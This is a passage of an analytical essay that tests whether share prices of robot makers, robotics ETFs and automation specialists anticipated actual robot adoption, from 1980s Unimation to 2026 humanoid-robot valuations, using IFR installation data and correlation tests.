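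Shipments and imports totaled $314 million in 1984 and at most $332 million in 1989, including some American-made robots sold abroad. The department put imports at 62.7% of the market in 1989, which implies that American buyers spent about $289 million. Their purchases therefore held roughly level in dollars, though consumer prices rose by about a fifth over the same years. American makers' shipments fell by a third because buyers switched to foreign suppliers. Imports were 11% of the market in 1982, by Hogge and Cutchin's count. Their value doubled from 1984 to 1989 even though the dollar weakened after 1985, which should have made foreign robots more expensive.

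The Commerce Department and the Chicago Fed both partly blame American designs. The early machines were often too complicated, and buyers found Japanese and European robots simpler and cheaper. Japan's government had also helped its makers with research programmes and low-interest loans, and a large home market let them build in volume. According to the Chicago Fed, robot makers replied that American factories had been too cautious about using robots.

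Unimation's more specific problem was that its robots were hydraulic, while the car industry wanted electric ones. Munson recalls that Engelberger argued the point with GM's chief executive and lost, and that GM then announced its venture with Fanuc. Unimation's share of the American market fell from 44% in 1980 to 32% in 1982, before Westinghouse took over. Engelberger resigned in 1984, and Westinghouse sold the company to Stäubli, a European machinery maker, in 1988, at a price Munson does not give. The public shareholders who received $21 a share in 1982 were lucky in their timing, since Westinghouse bore the company's later troubles.

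Cincinnati Milacron, the second-largest robot maker in 1980, announced in February 1991 that it would sell out to Swiss-based Asea Brown Boveri. By then the Commerce Department considered the United States "nearly out of the industrial robot business". American factories kept buying robots, and orders reached a record in 1990, but imports filled more than 80% of third-quarter orders that year. The GM and Fanuc venture, the largest seller, imported most of its machinery from Japan.

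### The robots that arrived

The Associated Press counted 37,000 industrial robots in the United States in 1991. That was a quarter of the highest forecasts in Hunt and Hunt's table, 30% of Conigliaro's, and about three quarters of the lowest figure in Hunt and Hunt's own range. Orders in 1990 totaled about $500 million, compared with the $2 billion that Wall Street had expected and the $4 billion that boosters had predicted, not adjusted for inflation.

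Extrapolating the 1970s growth rate of about 30% a year would also have been too optimistic. It would have predicted that the 7,000 robots of 1982 would become some 57,000 by the end of 1990, but actual growth was nearer 23% a year. That was still fast, and a fivefold increase in eight years means that the technology worked and factories wanted it. But adoption did not rise above trend after the valuations of the early 1980s, and the companies did not earn the profits those valuations required, so the boom was hype by the test in the first section.

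Whether the expectations of the early 1980s were right depends partly on the date by which they are judged. *That Was Then* (LaWell, 2017) reports that robot use reached the level expected in the early 1980s in 2005. The article is based on an interview with Jeff Burnstein, who joined the trade association in 1983 and now heads its parent body, and it gives no numbers. If the expected level means the 75,000 to 150,000 robots that the industry forecast for 1990, the forecasts were about fifteen years early.

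That delay alone would have ruined the investment. At a discount rate of 10%, profits that arrive fifteen years late are worth 24% of what they would have been worth on time. An investor in 1982 who correctly predicted how many robots American factories would eventually use and the profit on each one, but expected those profits fifteen years too early, would have paid about four times too much. The profits also had to go to the company whose shares the investor owned, and by 2005 Stäubli had owned Unimation for seventeen years.

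## Industrial robot makers against robot installations since 2008

The data since 2008 are much better than those for the 1980s, which consist of scattered share prices and conflicting counts of robots. The IFR now counts installations every year using a single definition, and shares in the biggest robot makers trade daily. No published study appears to have compared these makers' valuations with later installations, but the public figures allow a simple comparison.

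The industry calls Fanuc and Yaskawa of Japan, the Swiss-based group ABB and Germany's Kuka the big four. Fanuc was GM's partner in the 1980s, and ABB bought Cincinnati Milacron's robot business in 1991. The yearly comparison uses Fanuc and ABB, with Yaskawa's prices on particular dates as a check. It leaves out Kuka because the Chinese appliance maker Midea had bought about 95% of its shares by January 2017.

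### Eighteen years of figures

The table's share columns give the year-end price of each company's US-listed shares, then how many percentage points the year's return was above or below the market's. The market here is the MSCI World, an index of large and mid-sized companies in developed countries. All returns are in dollars and include dividends.

| Year | Installations (thousands) | Growth | Stock (millions) | Fanuc, year-end | Fanuc minus market | ABB, year-end | ABB minus market |
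|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 113 | −1% | 1.0 | | | | |
| 2009 | 60 | −47% | 1.0 | $6.38 | +7 | | |
| 2010 | 121 | +102% | 1.1 | $10.48 | +53 | | |
| 2011 | 166 | +37% | 1.2 | $10.84 | +9 | | |
| 2012 | 159 | −4% | 1.3 | $13.90 | +12 | $12.79 | −1 |
| 2013 | 178 | +12% | 1.4 | $13.94 | −26 | $16.88 | +5 |
| 2014 | 221 | +24% | 1.5 | $12.83 | −13 | $13.90 | −23 |
| 2015 | 254 | +15% | 1.6 | $14.37 | +13 | $12.08 | −12 |
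| 2016 | 304 | +20% | 1.8 | $14.40 | −7 | $14.96 | +16 |
| 2017 | 400 | +32% | 2.1 | $21.54 | +27 | $19.69 | +9 |
| 2018 | 422 | +6% | 2.4 | $14.46 | −24 | $14.48 | −18 |
| 2019 | about 385 | −9% | 2.8 | $18.21 | −2 | $19.10 | +4 |
| 2020 | 389 | +1% | 3.1 | $24.69 | +20 | $23.16 | +5 |
| 2021 | 526 | +35% | 3.5 | $21.29 | −36 | $32.52 | +19 |
| 2022 | 553 | +5% | 3.9 | $14.87 | −12 | $28.00 | +4 |
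| 2023 | 541 | −2% | 4.3 | $14.63 | −25 | $41.92 | +26 |
| 2024 | 542 | 0% | 4.7 | $13.04 | −30 | $52.31 | +6 |
| 2025 | just over 600 | +11% | 5.0 | about $19 | about +26 | $73.64 | +20 |

The installation counts up to 2012 come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR)'s *Executive Summary World Robotics 2016 Industrial Robots* (2016), and those for 2013 to 2018 from the IFR's *Worldwide distribution of industrial robots* (2019). Later counts come from Müller's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2023 Industrial Robots* (2023) and *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). The 2019 count is an estimate because the regional totals, which add up to 376,000, leave out robots whose destination the IFR doesn't know, usually 8,000 to 10,000 a year. Several of the robot stock figures are interpolations from the IFR's growth rates. For 2010 the IFR gave only a range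 of 1.035 to 1.3 million, which *Robots and humans as co-workers* (2015) quotes.

The share prices are from Macrotrends' *Fanuc* and *ABB*, which adjust past prices for dividends. The Fanuc series stops in May 2025, so its 2025 entry uses the yen prices in UBS's *Research Disclosures & Disclaimers*, which rose 47% between early December 2024 and early December 2025.

Over the whole period, robot installations grew more than an investment in Fanuc. Yearly installations were 4.8 times as high in 2024 as in 2008, while money invested in Fanuc at the end of 2008 had grown 2.8-fold by the end of 2024. The MSCI World grew about 5.5-fold over the same time. ABB grew 5.8-fold from the end of 2012 to the end of 2025, compared with about 4.2-fold for the market, but robots are a small part of its business.

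### The lead test

The lead test pairs a company's share return above the market in one year with the growth in installations in the same year and one, two and three years later. For example, Fanuc beat the market by 20 percentage points in 2020, and the one-year version pairs this with the 35% growth in installations in 2021. The correlation summarises the pairs on a scale from −1 to 1. In the one-year version, it is close to 1 if installations always grew fastest the year after Fanuc's best years, and close to 0 if there is no relation. If investors foresaw adoption, the correlations for later years should be clearly positive. Subtracting the market's full return is reasonable for Fanuc because Infront Analytics estimates its beta against Japan's Nikkei 225 index at 1.04 over the three years to mid-2025.

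The 2009 collapse and the 2010 rebound are so large that they can outweigh all the other years. Robot sales set a record in the first half of 2008, but orders fell sharply in the last quarter, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2009* (2009). That shock hit the whole economy, so the second column of results leaves out growth in 2009 and 2010. The number of pairs is in brackets.

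| Growth in installations | Fanuc, all years | Fanuc, without growth in 2009 and 2010 | ABB, returns from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same year | 0.40 (17) | 0.07 (15) | 0.01 (14) |
| One year later | 0.33 (16) | 0.46 (15) | 0.06 (13) |
| Two years later | −0.05 (15) | −0.05 (15) | −0.35 (12) |
| Three years later | −0.24 (14) | −0.24 (14) | −0.81 (11) |

With 17 pairs, two unrelated series would produce a correlation stronger than 0.48, positive or negative, about one time in twenty, and researchers usually disregard anything weaker. The cut-off rises to 0.51 with 15 pairs and 0.60 with 11. None of Fanuc's correlations reaches it. The largest, 0.46, depends heavily on one pair, Fanuc's 53-point lead over the market in 2010 and the 37% growth in installations in 2011, when factories were still catching up after the crisis. Without that pair it falls to 0.24. Fanuc's share performance has no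 positive correlation with growth in installations two or three years later.

ABB's correlation of −0.81 passes the cut-off, but it has the wrong sign, because installations grew fastest three years after ABB's shares had done badly. Adding the euro returns for 2009 to 2011 from *ABB Aktie*, a German share page, barely changes it. Two pairs of years matter most. ABB trailed the market by 23 points in 2014, before installations jumped in 2017, and by 18 points in 2018, before they jumped in 2021. Without those two pairs the correlation is −0.49, which is within the range of chance for nine pairs. Robot demand tends to surge every three or four years, so a slump in industrial shares after one surge can easily fall about three years before the next. The correlation is no evidence that ABB's investors foresaw robot adoption.

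The test is too weak to rule out that share prices modestly lead installations. If the true correlation were 0.3, a sample of 17 years would show a significant result only about one time in five. Researchers would need about 85 years of data to detect it four times out of five. Fanuc's one-year correlation of 0.33 has a plausible range of about −0.2 to 0.7. Yearly data also hide leads of a few months, and the years are not independent, because one business cycle spans several of them. Monthly order data would give more observations but would test only whether investors follow companies' orders.

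### The federation's forecasts as a rival

Investors could also have read the IFR's forecasts, published each September. The table compares seven of them with actual installations and with a simple trend that extends the average growth of the previous five years. All figures are in thousands of robots.

| IFR report | Year forecast | IFR forecast | Five-year trend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
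| 2016 | 2016 | 290 | 294 | 304 |
| 2016 | 2019 | 414 | 459 | about 385 |
| 2019 | 2019 | 421 | 502 | about 385 |
| 2019 | 2022 | 584 | 842 | 553 |
| 2023 | 2023 | 590 | 590 | 541 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 600 | 630 | 542 |
| 2025 | 2025 | 575 | 580 | just over 600 |

Forecasts by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) missed actual installations by 7% on average, and extending the past trend missed by 19%. The trend did worst after the boom of 2013 to 2018, when extending 19% yearly growth would have put installations in 2022 at more than 800,000. The IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019) assumed that growth would slow to 12% a year after a flat 2019, and its forecast for 2022 was only 6% too high. Four of the seven IFR forecasts are for the year in which the IFR published them, so its staff had already seen several months of orders.

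Fanuc's share price predicted the direction of the International Federation of Robotics' (IFR) forecast errors no better than always guessing that the forecast was too high. Each method was right in five of the seven cases. The share price counted as right if installations beat the forecast when Fanuc had beaten the market in the last full year before the report, or fell short when it had trailed. Always guessing "too high" was not a safe rule in earlier years, either. The IFR's *248,000 Industrial Robots Revolutionising the Global Economy* (2016), published in June of that year, predicted 2.3 million robots in service by 2018, and the stock reached 2.44 million.

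Investors were ahead of industry opinion in 2012. *What's happening to the big industrial robot stocks* (Tobe, 2012) reported on 2 June that shares in the big four robot makers had fallen 20% since January, while the Dow Jones index was level. Tobe was puzzled, because 2011 had been a great year for robot sales and the industry expected 2012 to be just as good. Installations fell by 4% in 2012 but grew by 12% and 24% in the next two years, so anyone who took the fall in share prices as a sign of more than one slow year would have been wrong.

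### The rise of 2017 and the fall of 2018

Fanuc's shares rose by 50% in 2017, and robot installations worldwide rose by 32%, the biggest increase since the recovery of 2011. Installations in China rose by 62%. The boom surprised both investors and forecasters. Fanuc had trailed the market in 2016, and the IFR's September 2016 report implied about 330,000 installations in 2017, but the actual number was 400,000.

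In March 2017, during the surge, *Why robot stocks will rise in the age of Trump* (Kirkpatrick, 2017) reported a prediction by the magazine Barron's that shares in Fanuc, Yaskawa, Kuka and the American company Rockwell would gain sharply in the coming years as rich countries replaced expensive workers with robots. The prediction was right about robots, as yearly installations were 78% higher in 2024 than in 2016. But an investor who bought Fanuc shares at the end of 2016 had lost 9% by 2024, including dividends.

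Fanuc's share price peaked at about $27 in 2018 and ended the year at $14.46. But robot installations set a record that year, which the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) called a surprise, and did not fall until 2019. As late as September 2019, the IFR expected no fall. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reported that installations fell 16% in North America, 13% in Asia and 5% in Europe in 2019, the first declines after six years of growth. Later revisions reduced the drop in Asia to about 10%.

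This is the clearest case since 2008 of robot shares leading installations, by about a year. But investors did not need to see far ahead, because installations in China had already fallen by 1% in 2018, and those in the electronics industry by 14%. The slowdown also appeared in the makers' accounts. Yaskawa (2025) reports that its sales in China rose from ¥81 billion to ¥103 billion in fiscal year 2017, did not grow in 2018, and fell to ¥80 billion in 2019. Its earnings per share fell from ¥161 to ¥59 in fiscal year 2019.

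Fanuc's shares also began to recover before its business did. According to Kratisto Investing's *Fanuc Forecasting The Bottom, While Investors Price In The Recovery* (2019), the business was still getting worse in April 2019 and looked unlikely to hit bottom until the autumn, but the shares had already risen nearly 30% since January. Most of that gain came from a rising market, and over the whole of 2019 Fanuc slightly trailed the MSCI World.

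### Record installations and falling shares

The pandemic kept robot installations flat in 2020, but Fanuc's shares rose by 36% that year and reached a record close of $27.54 on 11 February 2021. Installations grew by 35% in 2021, largely because people working from home bought more electronics and factories expanded to make them. From 2021 to 2023 installations averaged 540,000 a year, about a sixth above the 2015–2020 trend. The 2020 rise in Fanuc's shares therefore counts as anticipation.

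Shareholders still did badly. Fanuc trailed the market by 36, 12 and 25 percentage points in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and an investor who bought its shares at the end of 2020 had lost 47% four years later. Yaskawa's shares also fell, from about €41 in August 2021 to €17 in August 2025, according to *Yaskawa Electric Aktie*. Some of these losses came from the steep rise in interest rates in 2022, which lowered the value of distant profits, but that rise also affected the MSCI World.

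The shares also fell before installations stalled. Installations hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, although the IFR had expected 600,000 in 2024. Some of the robots installed in 2023 had been ordered earlier. Müller attributes Europe's record that year to makers finishing delayed projects and clearing a backlog from the supply-chain disruptions. Investors who watch new orders would have seen demand weakening while installations were still near their peak. ABB faced the same robot market, but its shares beat the MSCI World every year from 2019 to 2025, which suggests that investors had other reasons to buy them.

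### The rally of 2025 and 2026

The latest rise in share prices began after robot orders had started to recover. Müller reports growing orders in Asia and North America in the first quarter of 2025. Fanuc's shares fell by 18% between late January and late May, as the United States announced new tariffs, then rose from ¥3,892 in May to ¥5,907 in early December, on the dates UBS lists. In the autumn Fanuc raised its forecast of operating profit for the year by 10%. Foreign makers also benefited unusually strongly from the upturn. Their installations in China grew by 27% in 2025, while Chinese makers' grew by 15%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

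Most of the gain in Fanuc's share price came from a higher multiple of earnings. Its net income was only 2% higher than a year earlier in the quarter to September 2025, and 13% higher in the quarter to December. On 20 January 2026 Google Finance showed the shares at ¥6,541, or 38.8 times earnings, with a dividend yield of about 1.6%. For a buyer at that price to earn 8% a year, including dividends, the share price has to rise by about 6.4% a year, to 1.9 times its starting level after ten years. If Fanuc then trades at 20 times earnings, its profit must have grown 3.6-fold, or about 14% a year. On 6 April Google Finance showed a lower price of ¥5,492 and a multiple of 31.7, and the same calculation gives 11% a year. Fanuc also held cash and short-term investments worth about an eighth of its market value, which slightly reduces the profit growth required.

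The IFR expects installations to grow by 7% to 8% a year until 2029. For investors who bought Fanuc shares in early 2026 to earn their 8%, the company's profits would have to grow much faster than that. This would require a larger market share, higher margins, more valuable robots or a boom in installations that the IFR does not foresee. Investors may expect AI to bring this growth. In July 2026 Yaskawa, Fanuc and Kawasaki announced a joint venture in "physical AI", with possible uses in factories, hospitals and homes, according to Google Finance.

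Robots may not have been the main cause of the rise, though. Over the year to 4 March 2026, Yaskawa gained 14% and the Nikkei 225 about 51%, according to Trading Economics. Japanese machinery makers with little connection to robots did far better than Yaskawa. Komatsu, which makes construction equipment, rose 60%. Fanuc gained 78% over the year to mid-2026, according to Börse Stuttgart. Yaskawa then caught up briefly and dropped again. According to StoxRay, its shares stood at ¥4,783 on 9 October 2026, down 31% in three months but still at 35 times earnings, even though its profit had fallen 38% in its latest fiscal year.

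### More robots, the same money

The simplest reason robot makers' share prices diverge from the number of robots installed is that robots have become cheaper. The IFR has published the total value of installations, excluding software and surrounding equipment, alongside the number of units.

| Year | Robots installed | Value of installations | Average per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 253,748 | $11.1 billion | $43,700 |
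| 2018 | 422,271 | $16.5 billion | $39,100 |
| 2024 | 542,076 | $16.7 billion | $30,800 |

Between 2018 and 2024, the number of robots factories installed each year rose 28%, while their total annual spending on robots rose 1% and fell after inflation. The drop in the average price per robot overstates the drop for any given model, because buyers have moved towards small robots for electronics and a weak yen has made Japanese robots cheaper in dollars. Either way, shareholders' returns depend on total revenue, and a correct forecast in 2018 of the number of robots sold in 2024 would have been of little use in predicting that revenue.

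The big four also sell a shrinking share of the robots. Chinese makers supplied 25% of the robots installed in China in 2013, 29% in 2015 and 55% in 2025, and China's share of the world market rose from 27% in 2015 to 59% in 2025. World installations grew by about 137% between 2015 and 2025, but by only about 74% excluding Chinese makers' sales at home. Yaskawa's accounts show the effect of both trends. According to StoxRay, its sales in the year to February 2026 were just 14% higher than in the 2018 fiscal year and its net income was 14% lower, while world installations had risen by 42%. The yen weakened a great deal in between, which should have boosted the reported results of a company that sells most of its products abroad.

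Even a perfect forecast of the robot business would not have perfectly predicted these companies' share prices, because they also sell other products. Robots made up only 43% of Fanuc's sales in the nine months to December 2025, according to Insider Monkey's *FANUC Corp (FANUY) Strengthens Its Position in AI-Enabled Industrial Robotics*. The rest came mainly from the controls and motors inside machine tools, and from other machines that Fanuc makes. ABB mostly makes electrical equipment, motors and control systems for industrial plants. In October 2025 it agreed to sell its robotics business to the Japanese technology investor SoftBank for about $5.4 billion, roughly 4% of ABB's market value at the end of that year. Even if the robotics business had doubled in value, the effect on ABB's share price would have been hard to see.

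## Young automation companies and robotics funds

Younger specialists are closer to pure plays than Fanuc or ABB, and some funds hold dozens of them. But people mostly remember the specialists that became famous for succeeding or collapsing, so a fair comparison has to pick companies or funds by a rule that doesn't depend on how they fared.

### What happens after a themed fund launches

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds a basket of shares and trades on an exchange like a single share. In *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space*, Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues (2022) studied 1,007 ETFs that held American shares between 1993 and 2019. Of these, 508 tracked broad indexes and 499 were specialised, with 404 covering one sector or industry and 95 covering a theme that crossed several industries, such as clean energy or AI. A manager can bring a new ETF to market in as little as 75 days,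 so launches closely follow investor enthusiasm.

The study first tracked the shares each fund held at launch over the previous two years. It measured attention by the number of news articles about a company, relative to its market value, and by how positive the articles were. Shares held by specialised funds scored higher on both. They had also beaten the market by about 1.0% a month, against 0.7% for shares held by broad funds, and they traded at an average of 30 times yearly sales, against 9 times. A few extreme companies can distort such an average, and the gap in price-to-book ratios was much smaller, 3.1 against 3.0.

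To measure returns after launch, Ben-David and colleagues grouped funds by age, from one to sixty months. They compared each group's returns with those predicted from four known influences: the whole market, company size, share price relative to book value, and recent price momentum. Specialised funds fell short by about 0.5% a month in their first five years. This adds up to about 30%, or about 25% if compounded. Broad funds had a much smaller shortfall, which could have been chance. After five years, the specialised funds' shortfall also shrank to a level that could have been chance.

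Fees can't explain a loss of this size. Specialised funds charged only about 0.15 percentage points a year more than broad ones, while the shortfall was nearly 6% a year. The indexes the funds tracked, which have no fees, showed the same pattern, rising before the funds launched and losing those gains afterwards.

Investors might also accept a poor return if a fund insured them against another loss. A taxi driver, for example, could buy shares in driverless-car companies to offset his lost income if driverless cars replaced him. Two tests by Ben-David and colleagues did not support this explanation. If specialised funds insured against a widely shared risk, shares that moved in the opposite direction to the funds should have paid investors extra for bearing that risk, but they did not. People who wanted insurance should also have kept their money in the funds after losses. Instead, new investment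 fell faster than it did for broad funds, and 30% of the specialised funds had closed by the end of 2019, compared with 17% of the broad ones.

The remaining explanation is that the holdings were overpriced, and the study has direct evidence for this. Press coverage of the companies soured right after the launches. Analysts' forecasts of long-term profit growth also proved too high, and analysts kept cutting them. This points to disappointed hopes of profit rather than a rise in the return investors required, which causes the crash in Pástor and Veronesi's model.

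The size of the loss depends on how researchers adjust for risk. Specialised funds held many fast-growing, unprofitable companies, and such companies have tended to give poor returns whether or not a fund owns them. Adjusting for that cuts the early shortfall to about 4% a year, which is still statistically significant. An earlier study found roughly flat returns after launch, but it included only funds that survived at least three years. These returns do not measure adoption, because investors can overpay for a technology whether or not it spreads.

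Alex Bryan, an analyst at the fund-research firm Morningstar, says in *The problem with themes like robotics* (Powell, 2020) that investors in thematic funds are betting that the trend will happen, that the companies in the fund will profit from it, and that their share prices don't already reflect it. Only 45% of the thematic funds on the market at the end of 2009 survived the next ten years, and 26% of the survivors beat the MSCI World. An investor who picked one of the original funds at random therefore had about a 12% chance of choosing one that survived and beat the index.

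### The robotics funds

The two main robotics funds are ROBO, launched in October 2013, and BOTZ, launched in 2016. The MSCI ACWI, an index of shares in developed and emerging markets, is a fair benchmark because both funds invest worldwide.

| | Robotics fund, yearly return | MSCI ACWI, yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| ROBO, launch to late November 2026 | about 8% | about 10% (from the end of 2013) |
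| BOTZ, last ten years | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| BOTZ, last five years | −2.6% | 10.1% |

Over ten years, $10,000 grew to about $22,600 in BOTZ and $32,200 in the world index. The BOTZ returns are from the fund manager's page, which carries *AI Monetization Is Reinforcing the Infrastructure Buildout* (Caspi). The world index returns are from MSCI (2026) and run to 30 October 2026.

Stock Analysis' *ROBO Global Robotics & Automation Index ETF (ROBO)* reports an average return of 9.85% a year since launch, calculated when the shares traded at about $81. The price then fell to $62.56 on 20 November 2026, according to Trackinsight's *ROBO Global Robotics & Automation ETF* (2026), and recovered to $66.71, according to Morningstar's *Robo Global® Robotics&Automation ETF*. At $66.71, the average return is about 8% a year. ROBO's annual fee of 0.95% accounts for roughly half of its gap with the world index.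 BOTZ's gap is nearly four percentage points a year, and most of it comes from the shares it holds, since the index it follows returned only 8.9%.

Over the same ten years, yearly robot installations roughly doubled. Prices and installations also moved differently from year to year. In 2022, BOTZ lost 43%, according to Trefis (2026), while installations rose 5%.

The rally of 2025 and 2026 is the strongest evidence for treating the funds as forecasts of adoption. ROBO returned 53.5% in the year to June 2026, twice as much as a fund that tracks the S&P 500, according to Trefis' *ROBO Global Robotics & Automation Index ETF (ROBO)* (2026). Over the ten years to the end of June, the index that ROBO tracks returned 14.1% a year before fees, according to VettaFi's *ROBO Global Robotics and Automation Index* (2026). That was probably more than the world index returned. ROBO's shares then fell by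 31% from their high of $90.51 to the November low. Investors judging the theme over the same thirteen years would have reached opposite conclusions in June and November.

Robots were only part of the reason for the rally. VettaFi's *ROBO Index 2nd QTR 2026 Commentary* (2026) attributes it to a boom in computer chips and a recovery in factory automation orders after a slump of two and a half years. The main American index of chip shares rose 88% that quarter, its best since it began in 1994. Earnings per share at the companies in the index were 34% higher than a year before, and sales were 16% higher. Much of the enthusiasm therefore followed results companies had already reported.

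The funds' valuations fell even as their companies grew. Trefis puts ROBO's holdings at 6.25 times sales at the end of 2021 and 3.59 times in June 2026. The fund's price rose by a fifth over that period, so the sales behind each share roughly doubled. Figures on the same page imply that the earnings behind each share rose by only about 30%. The fund changes its holdings every quarter, so these are not the growth rates of a fixed set of companies.

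The funds also hold companies whose main business isn't robots. BOTZ's largest holding in November 2026 was Intuitive Surgical, which makes surgical robots, at 10.6% of the fund, but another 7% was in the chipmaker Nvidia. ROBO's largest holding on Stock Analysis' list is Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines. According to Bryan, few companies focus purely on robotics and AI, so a fund must either hold only a few stocks or define the theme loosely.

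### Specialists chosen by when they listed

Looking at one technology at a time allows a closer comparison of share prices and adoption. The table shows the most valuable company in each of four groups of specialists that were already listed by a cut-off date. Sales are the companies' own figures, and peak values are approximate.

| Group | Most valuable company at its peak | Its sales, then and later | Adoption |
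|---|---|---|---|
| 3D printer makers listed in the US by the end of 2013 | 3D Systems, about $10 billion, 19 times sales | $513 million in 2013, $440 million in 2024 | Industry revenue quadrupled between 2013 and 2020 |
| Makers of lidar (laser sensors for vehicles) listed in the US in 2020 and 2021 | Luminar, over $10 billion, more than 700 times sales | $14 million in 2020, $75 million in 2024 | Over a million sensors a year by 2025, mostly from Chinese makers |
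| Makers of software robots listed by the end of 2021 | UiPath, over $40 billion, more than 65 times sales | $608 million in the year to January 2021, $1.43 billion in the year to January 2025 | UiPath's customers rose from about 8,000 to 10,800 |
| Surgical robot makers listed by the end of 2000 | Intuitive Surgical, about $215 billion, 26 times sales | $27 million in 2000, $8.35 billion in 2024 | About 2.7 million operations in 2024 |

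3D printers build objects layer by layer from plastic or metal. In 2013 investors hoped that both factories and households would buy them in large numbers. 3D Systems and its main rival, Stratasys, had combined sales of about $1 billion in both 2013 and 2024, a fall of about a quarter after inflation. Both companies lost more than 90% of their peak market value. The consultancy Wohlers Associates predicted in 2014 that industry revenue would exceed $21 billion in 2020, but later put the actual figure at about $12.8 billion. Revenue still grew by more than 20% a year, but it had grown faster before the boom. Adoption therefore exceeded neither the earlier trend nor the forecast, and the profits never came, so the boom was hype by the test in the first section.

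Much of the later growth in cheap desktop printers went to companies whose shares investors could not have bought in 2013. Creality and Bambu Lab, two of the largest Chinese makers, were founded in 2014 and 2020. By June 2026, 3D printing companies made up only 0.6% of the index that ROBO follows.

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and most developers of driverless cars rely on it. Six lidar makers went public in the United States between September 2020 and August 2021: Velodyne, Luminar, Aeva, Ouster, Innoviz and AEye. Each did so by merging with a shell company that was already listed, which let it show investors forecasts of sales years ahead. Ouster absorbed Velodyne in 2023, and Luminar filed for bankruptcy in December 2025.

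Lidar sensors did spread. Hesai, a Chinese maker that listed in New York only in 2023, shipped about 500,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025, most of them for driver assistance in ordinary cars. Velodyne's best-known early sensor had cost about $75,000, and by 2025 Hesai was selling a car sensor for around $200. A forecast in 2020 that lidar would be common in new cars within a few years would have been right about China. But investors who acted on it by buying any of the six American-listed specialists at their peaks lost most of their money, because the gains went to buyers, through lower prices, and to foreign rivals.

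UiPath sells software robots, which are programs that do clerical work by operating other programs, for example by copying figures from an invoice into an accounting system. The company went public in April 2021 at $56 a share and traded above $80 the next month. By the end of 2024 the price was about $13, although sales had more than doubled. The number of customers grew by about a third, or 8% a year, so most of the extra sales came from existing customers who bought more. Investors had been right that demand would grow, but it would have had to grow far faster to justify a price of more than 65 times sales.

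Investors in Blue Prism, an earlier maker of software robots, had very different returns from the same technology depending on when they bought. The company listed in London in 2016 at 78 pence a share, and an American company, SS&C, bought it in 2022 for £12.75 a share. The first shareholders made about sixteen times their money, while anyone who bought near the peak in 2018 lost about half.

### The surgical robot that paid

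Intuitive Surgical sells the da Vinci, a multi-armed robot that surgeons control from a console. The company went public in June 2000 at $9 a share, or $2 adjusted for later stock splits. On 23 November 2026 the share price was $416.23, about 208 times as much, which is a return of roughly 22% a year over 26 years. The number of da Vinci operations grew from a few thousand a year to millions, and the company made a profit of $2.3 billion in 2024.

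Intuitive was one of three surgical robot makers on the American stock market in 2000. Integrated Surgical Systems, which made a robot for hip replacements, ceased operations in 2005. Computer Motion, Intuitive's closest rival, was losing money and fighting Intuitive in court over patents when Intuitive bought it in 2003. An investor who put equal amounts into all three would have made a large profit even if the other two stakes had become worthless, because Intuitive's shares gained 208 times their value. None of the six lidar makers had produced a comparable gain by the end of 2025.

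Intuitive was unusual in how much of its gains it could keep. The merger removed its main competitor, and the company had few others for nearly twenty years. Hospitals also had to keep buying from it because they must replace the da Vinci's instruments after a set number of operations. Instruments, servicing and leases now bring in more than four fifths of its revenue. Makers of robot arms in the 1980s had no similar source of repeat revenue, because customers could buy grippers and engineering from many suppliers.

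Even for a success like Intuitive, the share price is not a good guide to adoption from year to year. Its shares traded above $600 in January 2025 and were about 30% lower in November 2026, although hospitals kept performing more da Vinci operations.

### Driverless cars came from elsewhere

Driverless taxis are now widely used in several American cities. Waymo, the company behind most of them, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and has never been listed separately. It gave about 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, and in November 2026 Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* reported more than half a million.

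In 2021, investors could buy shares in three newly listed driverless-vehicle companies, all focused on lorries. TuSimple sold shares at $40 in April 2021 and left the Nasdaq in early 2024, after abandoning its American business. Embark, worth about $5 billion when it agreed to list, sold itself in 2023 for $71 million. Aurora survived and began driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025, but had very little revenue. Lidar makers gained little from Waymo, because Waymo designs its own sensors.

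Alphabet's shares were no better as a forecast of driverless cars, because Waymo made up so little of the company's value. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026, only about 3% of Alphabet's market value at the time. Someone who judged driverless cars in 2023 by the share prices of listed specialists such as TuSimple and Embark would have concluded that the technology was failing, just as Waymo's service began to grow quickly.

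### Humanoid robots

The latest enthusiasm is for humanoid robots, which have arms, legs and hands and are meant to do jobs designed for people. Barclays expects the market for them to reach $200 billion by 2035, according to headlines that Stock Analysis collects. That is about twelve times what factories worldwide spent on industrial robots in 2024. The research firm Omdia estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025. If a humanoid sold for $20,000 in 2035 and the forecast covered only the machines, makers would have to ship 10 million that year, so shipments would need to nearly double every year for ten years.

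Some private valuations imply that a company will win a large share of that market. Figure, an American start-up that had little revenue in 2025, raised money that September at a valuation of $39 billion. Investors who want 15% a year from such a risky company need it to be worth about $158 billion in 2035. If it were then valued at five times its sales, it would need yearly sales of about $32 billion, or 16% of the market that Barclays expects.

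Unitree, a Chinese maker, is much further along. It reported sales of about 1.7 billion yuan in 2025, from robot dogs as well as humanoids, and shipped more than 5,500 humanoids. In March 2026 it applied to list in Shanghai, planning to sell a tenth of the company for 4.2 billion yuan, which would value it at about 42 billion yuan, or 25 times sales. That is a higher multiple of sales than investors paid for 3D Systems in early 2014, but Unitree was already profitable and growing much faster.

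Parts suppliers may be a safer guide, because they report orders from many makers. Shares in Harmonic Drive Systems, a Japanese company whose precision gears go into the joints of humanoid robots, more than doubled in price in the second quarter of 2026. According to VettaFi, the company forecast a 141% rise in operating profit for the year to March 2027. But its gears also go into industrial robots, and orders for those were recovering at the same time, so humanoids may account for only a small part of the rise.

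In November 2025 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a bubble in humanoids. It counted more than 150 makers in China, many with similar products, and worried that they would crowd out research. That is three times the number of companies that entered the American robot industry in the early 1980s, when the rush of entrants was a poor guide to demand. But a crowded industry can still sell many robots, so the number of makers doesn't show how widely humanoids will be adopted. Chinese electric cars spread quickly despite a similar rush of entrants and brutal price competition, though many of their makers lost money.

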